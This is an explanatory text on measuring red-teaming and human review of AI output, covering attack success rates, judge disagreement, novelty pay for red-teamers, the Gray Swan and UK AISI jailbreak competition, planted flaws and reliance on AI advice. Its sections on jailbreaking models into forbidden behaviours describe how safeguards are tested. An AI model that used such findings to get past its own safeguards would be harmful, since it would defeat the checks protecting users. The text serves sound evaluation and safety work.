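Failures are harder to reproduce in an AI model than in ordinary software, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. If a failure occurs on 1% of tries, a colleague who repeats the test five times has about a 5% chance of seeing it. She would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. A report should therefore give both the number of failures and the number of tries. Rare failures can still matter, since a service that answers 100,000 such questions a day would fail about 1,000 times.

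A finding is more useful to the people who have to fix the problem if it clearly explains the cause. "The chatbot recommended the wrong antibiotic" describes one bad answer, while "The chatbot doesn't connect brand names with ingredients" implies that it will also fail with branded painkillers, which a colleague can check in a few minutes.

Red-teamers' findings may also differ from the problems that users meet. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, sorted conversations from three red-teaming projects and real conversations that users had flagged into 20 groups by topic. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with at most 1.3% of those from any red-teaming project. Some users may have flagged advice that was merely unhelpful, so red-teamers shouldn't necessarily copy this mix. But a team that never looks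 at user complaints could easily miss common failures.

There is little evidence about how organisations weigh these qualities. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them saw the work as searching an enormous space of possible prompts. They emphasised success rates, coverage (how much of the space they had tested) and diversity. Some warned that a large set of prompts can be redundant if many differ by only a few words, and one stressed efficiency because large experiments cost money. The other two saw red-teaming as a classification task with labelled answers. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews mostly show what academic researchers value.

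Researchers measure the diversity of attacks less often than these interviews might suggest. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 11 evaluated diversity.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Studies calculate attack success rates in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of two rates is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate measures its quantity accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

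Red-teaming studies make a similar mistake when they allow different numbers of attempts. Many count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The study sampled 392 responses per request when testing its own method and only one when testing the other, so the figures don't show which method works better.

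Red-teamers' measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, reported on a month-long public competition it ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to carry out 44 forbidden behaviours. The most resistant model failed in 1.47% of chats and the least resistant in 6.49%. However, participants eventually got every model to show every behaviour, so counting behaviours instead of chats would have given an attack success rate of 100% for every model.

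Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one attack method beat another by 32 percentage points on a small open model. When the researchers allowed each method at most five responses per request, the first method lost by 50 points. They had also simplified how the first method searched, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

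A rate can mislead even when two studies allow the same number of attempts, because some requests that researchers label as harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 such requests and found questions about ordinary matters, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline.

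Errors in scoring add another distortion. If a judge, human or automated, has a certain hit rate and false-alarm rate for recognising successful attacks, the measured success rate will on average be

hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge separately for each system and each method of attack.

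*Red Teaming*, a conference abstract that draws on measurement theory, concludes that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The same caution applies to comparing people. In the Gray Swan challenge, a person of average ability would have had a success rate about four times as high on the weakest model as on the strongest. An employer that wants to compare red-teamers fairly should give them the same targets, time and judges. Even then, trying unfamiliar ideas lowers a person's success rate, because most such ideas will fail.

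### How often raters disagree about success

Judges may disagree because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether the model did what the attacker requested, while others ask whether the output could do harm. For example, a model asked for fake news might write an absurd story that no reader would believe. Wan and colleagues found that automated evaluators disagreed about such a story. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

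Eight automated evaluators scored the same 1,040 responses from two models. Depending on the evaluator, a model's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, while a human annotator's labels showed little difference between the models.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, or 89%. They mostly agreed that failed attacks had failed, but they split on 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had counted as successes. The annotator was one of the researchers, and someone else might have labelled the responses differently.

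Nguyen and colleagues report an even larger gap. One attack method had a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an AI model assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses they read, 31 only restated the request. The 96.0% figure was therefore far too high, but nobody had checked the AI model's verdicts against human labels.

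People agree fairly well when asked a clear question. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters judged whether responses gave meaningful help with a harmful request. They agreed on 89.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.80. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a dataset in which three annotators labelled 400 responses as failed, partly successful or successful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823. That dataset includes outright refusals, which are easy to label and probably raised the agreement.

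Ambiguous responses are much harder to judge. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had one person label 618 responses, most of which had received conflicting verdicts or none from an automated grader. On the 341 with conflicting verdicts, the person and the grader agreed no more often than chance would predict. The person gave the same answer 93% of the time when relabelling 124 responses, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. But because only one person labelled them, we can't tell whether other people would have agreed with the grader. An employer that pays red-teamers for successes should have at least two people judge ambiguous responses.

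### Paying red-teamers for novelty

One way to discourage repetition is to pay red-teamers more for new findings. Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports two experiments on this idea that he ran with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet. They recruited 521 people through Prolific for the first experiment and 554 for the second. Each participant had three chats with a small language model and tried to make it produce harassing text.

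An automated tool from OpenAI scored each of the model's outputs for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program scored novelty by measuring how much an output's meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier output in the same experimental group. It ignored earlier outputs from the current chat, so people could refine an idea without losing novelty points.

Half the participants saw only the harassment score, and their best score in each chat determined their bonus. The others also saw the novelty score, and their bonus depended on harassment multiplied by novelty. Novelty ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so multiplying by it could only reduce the bonus. In the second experiment, novelty ran from 1 to 2, so multiplying by it could only increase the bonus. For example, an output with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.3 earned 0.8 of the full bonus under harm-only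 pay and 0.24 under novelty pay in the first experiment. In the second, its novelty score became 1.3, so it earned 1.04. If novelty pay had the same effect in both experiments, the amount of money was unlikely to be the reason.

The table gives average scores for the output with the highest combined score in each chat. It uses the 0-to-1 novelty scale for both experiments.

| | Harm-only pay, first experiment | Novelty pay, first experiment | Harm-only pay, second experiment | Novelty pay, second experiment |
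|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty pay lowered the combined score by 22% in the first experiment and 19% in the second. Harassment fell by 28% and 22%, while novelty hardly changed. The thesis calls both falls in the combined score significant, which is generous, because if novelty pay made no difference, gaps at least this large in either direction would occur 5.0% of the time in the first experiment and 7.4% in the second. Both experiments point the same way, so they are stronger evidence together, with a combined probability of about 0.8%. In each experiment, the fall in harassment is clearer than the fall in the combined score.

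Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, people paid for novelty sent slightly fewer messages per chat (8.5 compared with 9.3). In the second, the message counts were almost equal, yet the combined score still fell.

Walter and his co-authors suggest that people struggled to pursue two aims at once. This differs from the usual multitask problem, in which an employer can't measure one of the tasks, because here the employer measured and paid for both. When people in the two groups used the same broad approach, those paid for novelty generally got outputs that were less harassing, which fits their explanation. The novelty score also gave people little help in deciding what to do next, because it showed that others had already found something similar but not which areas were unexplored.

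Novelty pay looked better when the researchers ignored harmless outputs. Among outputs with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was 0.425 with novelty pay and 0.406 without it in the first experiment, and 0.419 and 0.403 in the second. In the first experiment, the combined score was higher with novelty pay at all four thresholds, though the small gap at the strictest threshold could be due to chance. In the second, it was clearly higher only at the strictest threshold.

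These comparisons are less convincing than the main result because they leave out the failures that novelty pay made more common. They also don't compare the same kinds of people, since those who still passed the threshold may have been more skilled if novelty pay made the task harder. The results suggest paying for novelty only above a minimum level of harm, but the experiments didn't test that scheme. The researchers applied the thresholds afterwards, and participants might have behaved differently if they had known about them.

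In both experiments, the half of participants who earned the larger bonuses produced nearly all of the total combined score. Some gap was inevitable, because the researchers divided people by bonuses that depended on much the same scores, but this one was large. Novelty pay didn't help even the higher-earning half. Walter and his co-authors conclude that selecting skilled people matters more than incentive design. An employer could test this by ranking people on their first chat and checking whether the ranking predicts their later results.

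Training might help too, because people in both groups relied mostly on approaches that seemed natural but worked poorly, and paying for novelty didn't lead them to better ones.

The experiments used an old model with weak safeguards, one kind of harm and participants who were mostly not professionals. Specialists who already know many ways to test a model might find it easier to look for novelty. The automated scores are another weakness. When Wan and colleagues tested an OpenAI moderation tool on other kinds of harm, it agreed with the human annotator less than any other evaluator did, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The novelty score could also treat two versions of the same flaw, such as an insult about politics and one about sport, as different because their subjects differed.

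### Scoring in bug bounties and competitions

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report security flaws. They typically reward novelty by paying only the first person to report a flaw. The Gray Swan challenge instead ranked people by "unique breaks", so repeating the same success didn't raise anyone's rank.

| | Typical bug bounty | UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | A valid flaw that the company didn't know about | Getting a model to show a listed behaviour |
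| Someone else has already found it | Usually no payment | Still counts towards a person's rank |
| Severity | More severe flaws earn more | Every break counts equally in the ranking |
| Being first | Usually essential | Breaks ties and can earn a separate prize |
| Who decides | The company or the bounty platform | An automated judge, with UK AISI reviewing appeals |

Rewards can direct people's attention. Walter cites a study of bug bounties in which higher payments led people to concentrate on more valuable targets. But paying only for the first report encourages people to submit quickly, perhaps before they understand the cause of the bug. A company could let the first reporter claim a finding with a short note and explain it within a week.

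Gray Swan's fixed list makes red-teamers easier to compare because everyone has the same targets, but it also gives them less reason to report a serious failure that isn't on the list. Counting breaks also can't separate people who complete the list. The top five each had 924 unique breaks, exactly 44 behaviours times 21 models, so they may have broken every combination that counted. Speed decided their order, though the fastest hadn't necessarily found the most serious problems.

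The other prizes partly made up for this. The person in fourth place won $9,262 in total, more than the overall winner's $7,332, although the prize for fourth place was only $1,250. The organisers also paid people for being first to break a particular combination and for reporting models that refused harmless requests. Separate prizes let organisers reward several kinds of contribution without asking people to maximise a single combined score.

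### Steering red-teamers towards gaps

An employer can also tell red-teamers which failures to look for. In Weidinger and colleagues' project, 227 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model in January 2024. Each received computer-generated instructions on which rule to try to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. Red-teamers chose the topic themselves. They were paid for their time, so they gained nothing by repeating easy successes.

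The instructions made conversations about gender and race, which the project had targeted, much more common than in two earlier projects with more open instructions. The researchers describe the coverage as comparably broad, based on a plot of the conversations, but by their counts it seems to have been no more even. The three largest topic groups contained 56% of the project's conversations, compared with 52% for an earlier project by Anthropic and 43% for one at the DEF CON hacker conference. Detailed instructions therefore seem useful when an employer knows which areas it has neglected, but some open exploration is still needed to find problems that nobody thought to list.

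The project also matched raters to harms. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and people from the targeted demographic group judged most of those about hate speech and stereotypes. In the hate-speech conversations, raters from the targeted group reported a broken rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other raters. The difference for stereotypes, 44% compared with 41%, could easily be due to chance. For the two rules combined, the paper gives the other raters' figure as 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The table is probably closer to the truth, because the other raters' separate figures are both 41%.

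A group's higher flag rate might mean that its members recognise attacks that others miss, or only that they are stricter. The study had no reference answers that could distinguish these explanations. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have relevant experience and should have priority in judging it. That policy is reasonable, but it rests partly on a view about who should decide, which flag rates can't prove or disprove. Red-teamers who targeted their own group were not significantly more successful than others.

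When two raters differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third read the conversation and both explanations before giving a verdict. Some disagreements arose because the instructions were unclear on points such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule.

### When a red-teamer finds nothing

A red-teamer who reports no failures may have tested a safe system thoroughly or a weak one badly. A record of what she tried helps to tell these apart. Suppose her employer wants tests of 10 topics with 5 kinds of user in 4 languages, or 200 combinations. If she tried 180 of them, including the most dangerous, her empty report is much more informative than if she tried 20. She could still cover many combinations with feeble attempts, so a colleague should read a sample of the attempts and judge whether they were serious.

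The number of attempts limits what a report with no findings can show. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below about 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). This is weak evidence about other kinds of attempt. 300 small variations on one idea are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

An employer can test a red-teamer more directly by seeding a copy of the system with known flaws and counting how many she finds. In the pharmacy example, engineers might remove the rule about one drug interaction. They have to keep the altered copy away from customers, and it seems fair to tell red-teamers that some systems will contain planted flaws.

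Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists, and a red-teamer reports finding nothing. If she finds 80% of planted flaws like it, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 17%. If she finds only 20%, it falls to 44%, so her report barely changes the estimate.

A few planted flaws can't measure a red-teamer's ability precisely. If she finds 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, just as some of the weapon images inserted into airport scans look fake. Reintroducing real flaws that developers have already fixed would make the test more realistic, provided the red-teamer hasn't read about them.

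### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two independent testers can give an estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second tester found half of the first tester's 20. If she also found half of all the flaws, her 15 imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

One red-teamer found 20 flaws and the other found 15, with 10 in common, so together they found 25 different flaws. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), so about 5 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

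Chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 3 or 4 flaws. The estimate also depends on how people decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. It would rise to 37.5, with 10 or 11 flaws still to be found, if a stricter reader recognised only 8 matches, and fall to 25, with 2 still to be found, if a more generous reader counted 12. Someone should therefore group reports by cause before counting, or the 40 antibiotic brand names in the pharmacy example would count as 40 flaws.

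A more serious problem is that some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are really 60 flaws, 20 easy and 40 hard, and the testers, working independently, get these results.

| | Easy flaws (20) | Hard flaws (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester finds | 80%, or 16 | 10%, or 4 | 20 |
| Second tester finds | 60%, or 12 | 7.5%, or 3 | 15 |
| Both find, on average | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

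The totals are almost the same as before, so the method again estimates about 30 flaws, with 5 remaining, but 35 actually remain, nearly all of them hard. Both testers tend to find the easy flaws, so the overlap is large and makes it seem that they have found nearly everything. Estimating easy and hard flaws separately would correct this in principle, but the testers have only 0.3 hard flaws in common on average, so there would usually be no overlap to calculate from.

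Sharing tips has the same effect, because the testers then find the same flaws more often than they would independently. Specialising causes the opposite error. If one tester covers medical advice and another covers financial advice, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then gives no finite estimate, however few flaws exist.

The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If two independent testers with the same instructions find few of the same flaws, many flaws probably remain, and the employer should keep testing. A large overlap is weaker evidence, because both testers may have found only the easy flaws. An organisation that pays only for first reports should still record duplicates, and perhaps pay a little for them, because otherwise it won't know how much its testers' findings overlap.

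## Measuring a reviewer's judgement when an AI gives advice

Hit rates, agreement and gold scores measure a reviewer's judgement only if her decisions are her own. Many reviewers now see an AI's suggested answer before they decide. If their employer scores only the final decisions, it credits them with the AI's accuracy, and someone who accepts every suggestion unread will score as well as the AI.

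Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 items, and Dora and Erik each review all of its answers.

| | Dora | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected (out of 15) | 3 (20%) | 9 (60%) |
| Right AI answers spoiled (out of 85) | 2 (2.4%) | 8 (9.4%) |
| Final answers right | 86 | 86 |

Dora and Erik have the same score, but Erik catches three times as many of the AI's errors. If we treat overriding the AI as flagging an error, Dora's d′ from signal detection theory is 1.1 and Erik's is 1.6. He is better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and he also overrides it more readily.

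Their scores match only because this AI is right 85% of the time. Suppose each reviewer went on correcting the same share of wrong answers and spoiling the same share of right ones. With an AI that was right on 60 of the 100 items, Dora would finish with about 67 right and Erik with 78. With an AI that was right on 95, Dora would have 94 and Erik 89, and both would do better to leave its answers alone. An employer that knows only a reviewer's joint score can't predict how that reviewer will do with a different AI.

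Fifteen errors are too few to estimate either person's correction rate precisely. Dora's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%, and Erik's from 32% to 84%.

### Two rates of reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it by having people answer, see the advice and then answer again. They calculate two rates:

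- **Relative AI reliance:** of the items where the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share on which she switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the items where she started right and the AI was wrong, the share on which she kept her own answer.

Suppose Dora and Erik first answered the 100 items alone, and both got the same 78 right. The AI was right on 17 of the 22 items they missed and wrong on 10 of the 78 they got right.

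| | Dora | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer (out of 17) | 15 | 9 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 88% | 53% |
| Kept their own right answer (out of 10) | 3 | 9 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 30% | 90% |

Dora gives up most of her right answers when the AI contradicts her, while Erik ignores nearly half of the good advice he needs. The remaining 73 items don't count towards either rate, because Dora and Erik had already given the same answer as the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that when the answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

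Schemmer and colleagues say that people achieve appropriate reliance if their final answers are better than both their own first answers and the AI's. Dora and Erik both pass this test, as each scored 86 on their final answers, compared with 78 on their first answers and 85 for the AI. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the two rates are more informative.

Simpler measures are less useful. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. It is 81% for Dora and 37% for Erik, but neither figure shows whether they switched on the right items. Asking people to rate how much they rely on the AI is even simpler. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings had a correlation of only 0.425 with how often people followed the advice, explaining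 about 18% of the variation.

Another weakness of the two rates is that they judge each decision with hindsight. If an AI is right 90% of the time on some kind of item, and nobody could spot the exceptions, the best policy is to follow it every time. A reviewer who does so will still appear to rely on it too much in the other 10% of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It splits people's shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a loss from following it on the wrong items.

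Dora and Erik each disagreed with the AI on 27 items and ended up right on 18 of them. Suppose for simplicity that an ideal reviewer could always tell who was right. She would follow the AI on 17 items (63%) and get all 27 right.

- Dora followed the AI on 22 items. The best anyone could do while following it that often is 22 right, so she lost 5 by following it too often and 4 by choosing the wrong items.
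- Erik followed it on 10. The best possible result is then 20, so he lost 7 by following it too rarely and only 2 by choosing the wrong items.

Guo and colleagues propose telling people how accurate the AI is if they misjudge that, and using better incentives or displays if they make poor use of what they see. Erik mostly needs to learn that the AI is better than he thinks. Dora needs to learn that it is worse than she thinks, and she also needs help recognising its errors. In real work, reviewers would have no way to notice some AI errors, so the ideal score would be below 27 and someone would have to estimate it.

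### Three ways to separate the person from the tool

An employer can record the reviewer's answer before she sees the AI's advice, withhold the advice on some items, or give advice that the employer knows is wrong.

Of these designs, only asking for an answer first gives both reliance rates directly. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign*, the project on how AI agents handle private information, work this way. The main drawback is the extra time. If an item takes 30 seconds with advice, but 60 seconds alone and another 15 to reconsider, then testing 100 items a week adds 75 minutes. The design may also change what it measures, because a reviewer may be reluctant to abandon an answer she has already given. If only her final answer counts, she also has a reason to enter anything the first time just to see the advice, but scoring both answers removes that incentive.

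Withholding advice on a random sample of items shows how accurate the reviewer is alone. The sample has to be random because, if advice were withheld only when the AI's confidence was low, the items without advice would be the hard ones. At Dora's rates, she would make 8 more errors for every 100 items without advice. The employer would also need about 360 items with advice and 360 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 78% and 86% accuracy. She may take more care when she notices that there is no suggestion, or do worse because she is out of practice. The design gives only averages, so it can't show what she would have answered alone on an item where she followed the AI.

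The comparison is more precise when the same people judge the same items with and without AI advice. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms with and without AI support, in sessions four weeks apart, which gave them time to forget the scans. This design required 24 readings of each mammogram, so it is more practical for a study than for routine checks.

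The most efficient way to measure the correction rate is to deliberately show reviewers advice that is known to be wrong, and this becomes more important as the AI improves. An employer may need about 96 wrong suggestions to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. To provide that many, a random gold set would need 640 items if the AI errs on 15% of them, and about 9,600 if it errs on 1%.

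The employer should use only items with reference answers, so that a reviewer who accepts bad advice does no harm. Real past errors make a better test than invented ones, as with the flaws planted for red-teamers. If wrong advice becomes much more common than usual, reviewers may become suspicious and correct the advice more often than they would in ordinary work. They may also distrust the tool afterwards if they discover the test.

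*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias, meaning undue deference to a machine, if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion instead of the correct answer. This scoring can overstate the bias, because some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. For example, if 80% gave the wrong answer after the AI suggested it and 30% gave it without advice, the AI would account for only 50 of those 80 percentage points.

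### Radiologists who see wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

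| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after wrong advice. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so we can't tell exactly how many of the errors the suggestions caused. The suggestions were also staged, and a real tool might make different mistakes or make them less often.

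The table also shows how good advice can hide differences in skill. The most and least experienced groups were less than 3 points apart when the AI's suggestions were right, but almost 26 points apart when the suggestions were wrong. If the AI had been wrong on 5% of mammograms, and each group had scored the same on each kind of suggestion, their overall scores would have been 80.5% and 76.7%. An employer that looked only at overall scores might conclude that experience hardly matters.

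Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both deference to wrong suggestions and the tendency to reject what an algorithm offers. An employer that tests reviewers only with wrong advice would give full marks to someone who rejects everything, so the test should include right advice too.

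### Whether people improve on the AI

An evaluation should compare the joint score of the reviewer and the AI with the AI's score alone, and the combination often does worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine studies with different scoring systems.

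| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The losses occurred in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). There was a gain in tasks where they created something (+0.19), but it could have been due to chance.

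A set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks illustrates the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

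The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict how a particular team will do. Comparing the combination with the better of the person's and the AI's separate scores makes it look slightly worse than it is, because the better score tends to be the one that was lucky in that experiment. An employer may also have legal or safety reasons to keep a person involved even if the AI would score higher alone.

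The pattern seems to hold for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so errors in the data could have affected the estimates.

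Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a score for the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. An employer can easily make that comparison by scoring the AI's suggestions on the same gold items that the reviewers judge.

### Explanations and feedback

The evidence is mixed on whether people recognise bad advice better when the AI explains itself. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. The 2026 analysis compared different experiments, so something else that varied between them may explain the larger gain.

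Schemmer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations directly. They paid 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone judged 16 reviews twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer, and half the participants also saw which words had most influenced that answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This provided plenty of wrong advice but made the AI far less accurate than usual.

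| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without explanations, people in the study by Schemmer and colleagues switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance of 71.9%, the rate at which people kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people kept most of their right answers because they seldom changed any answer. With explanations, the two switching rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. However, the rise in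 AI reliance was only just significant, and neither group did significantly better than people working alone.

Other explanations only made people more compliant. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features. But relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 points. Measuring only one of these rates would have made the examples look like a clear success or a clear failure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 points. However, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors.

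Telling people the right answer afterwards may work better. Another chapter of Walter's thesis, written with Jan Biermann and John Horton, reports an experiment with 1,565 online workers in December 2021. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed how many dots an image contained, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. Both guesses could earn a bonus. The images had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed.

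The algorithm counted the dots in three small rectangles and scaled up the count. It took the rectangles only from the edges, where the dots were sparse, so its estimates were too low. One group of participants got an explanation of this method, which showed the rectangles but didn't mention the bias. A second group learned the true number of dots after each round, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

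| | Distance from the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Further | Worse |
| Feedback | Further | Better |
| Both | Furthest | No clear change |

All comparisons are with the group that got neither feedback nor an explanation. Feedback greatly reduced errors. On images that differed a good deal from the previous one, people's typical error was about 740 dots with neither and 320 with feedback alone. The estimated trends imply that errors fell by about 40% from the first round to the last with feedback, and grew by about 30% without it.

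The explanation made people rely less on a bad algorithm, but their own guesses were no better. An employer that counted overrides would have wrongly concluded that the explanation had improved people's judgement. Part of the loss in accuracy came from a few people who entered absurdly low guesses, perhaps because they had misunderstood the explanation. Accuracy was still worse without those guesses, but by much less. This is evidence against one explanation of one simple algorithm, and a clearer explanation might have helped.

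A fifth group got both kinds of help but saw evenly spread dots in every other round, which made the algorithm roughly unbiased in those rounds. Their final guesses were about 2.4 times as far from the algorithm's estimate in the biased rounds as in the others. Walter and his co-authors conclude that people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice. They may have, but distance is a poor measure of this, because someone who ignored the algorithm and guessed well would also end up further from a wrong estimate than from a right one.

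A better measure for numerical answers is how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If she first guesses 2,000 dots, sees an estimate of 1,500 and changes her guess to 1,800, she has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was close to the truth.

An employer could give reviewers similar feedback by revealing the right answer after each gold item, as airports do when a screener flags a projected weapon. The employer would then have to replace gold items more often, because reviewers would remember the answers.

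### When reviewers see only what the AI flags

Some tools point to possible errors instead of suggesting a decision. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of ChatGPT's code, so that human reviewers would miss fewer bugs. For each critique, the reviewer has to check both whether something is wrong at the point it identifies and whether the stated reason is correct.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI models criticise each step that AI agents took in customer-service and data-science tasks. Three experienced data scientists then rated separately whether each criticism flagged a real error and whether its reasoning was acceptable. They agreed with about 88% of the best model's flags but accepted its reasoning only about 65% of the time, so roughly a quarter of its correct flags came with a poor reason. If an employer scored only whether reviewers accepted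 the right flags, a reviewer who approved every flag unread would be right about 88% of the time. Asking reviewers to correct the reasons too would reveal more about their judgement.

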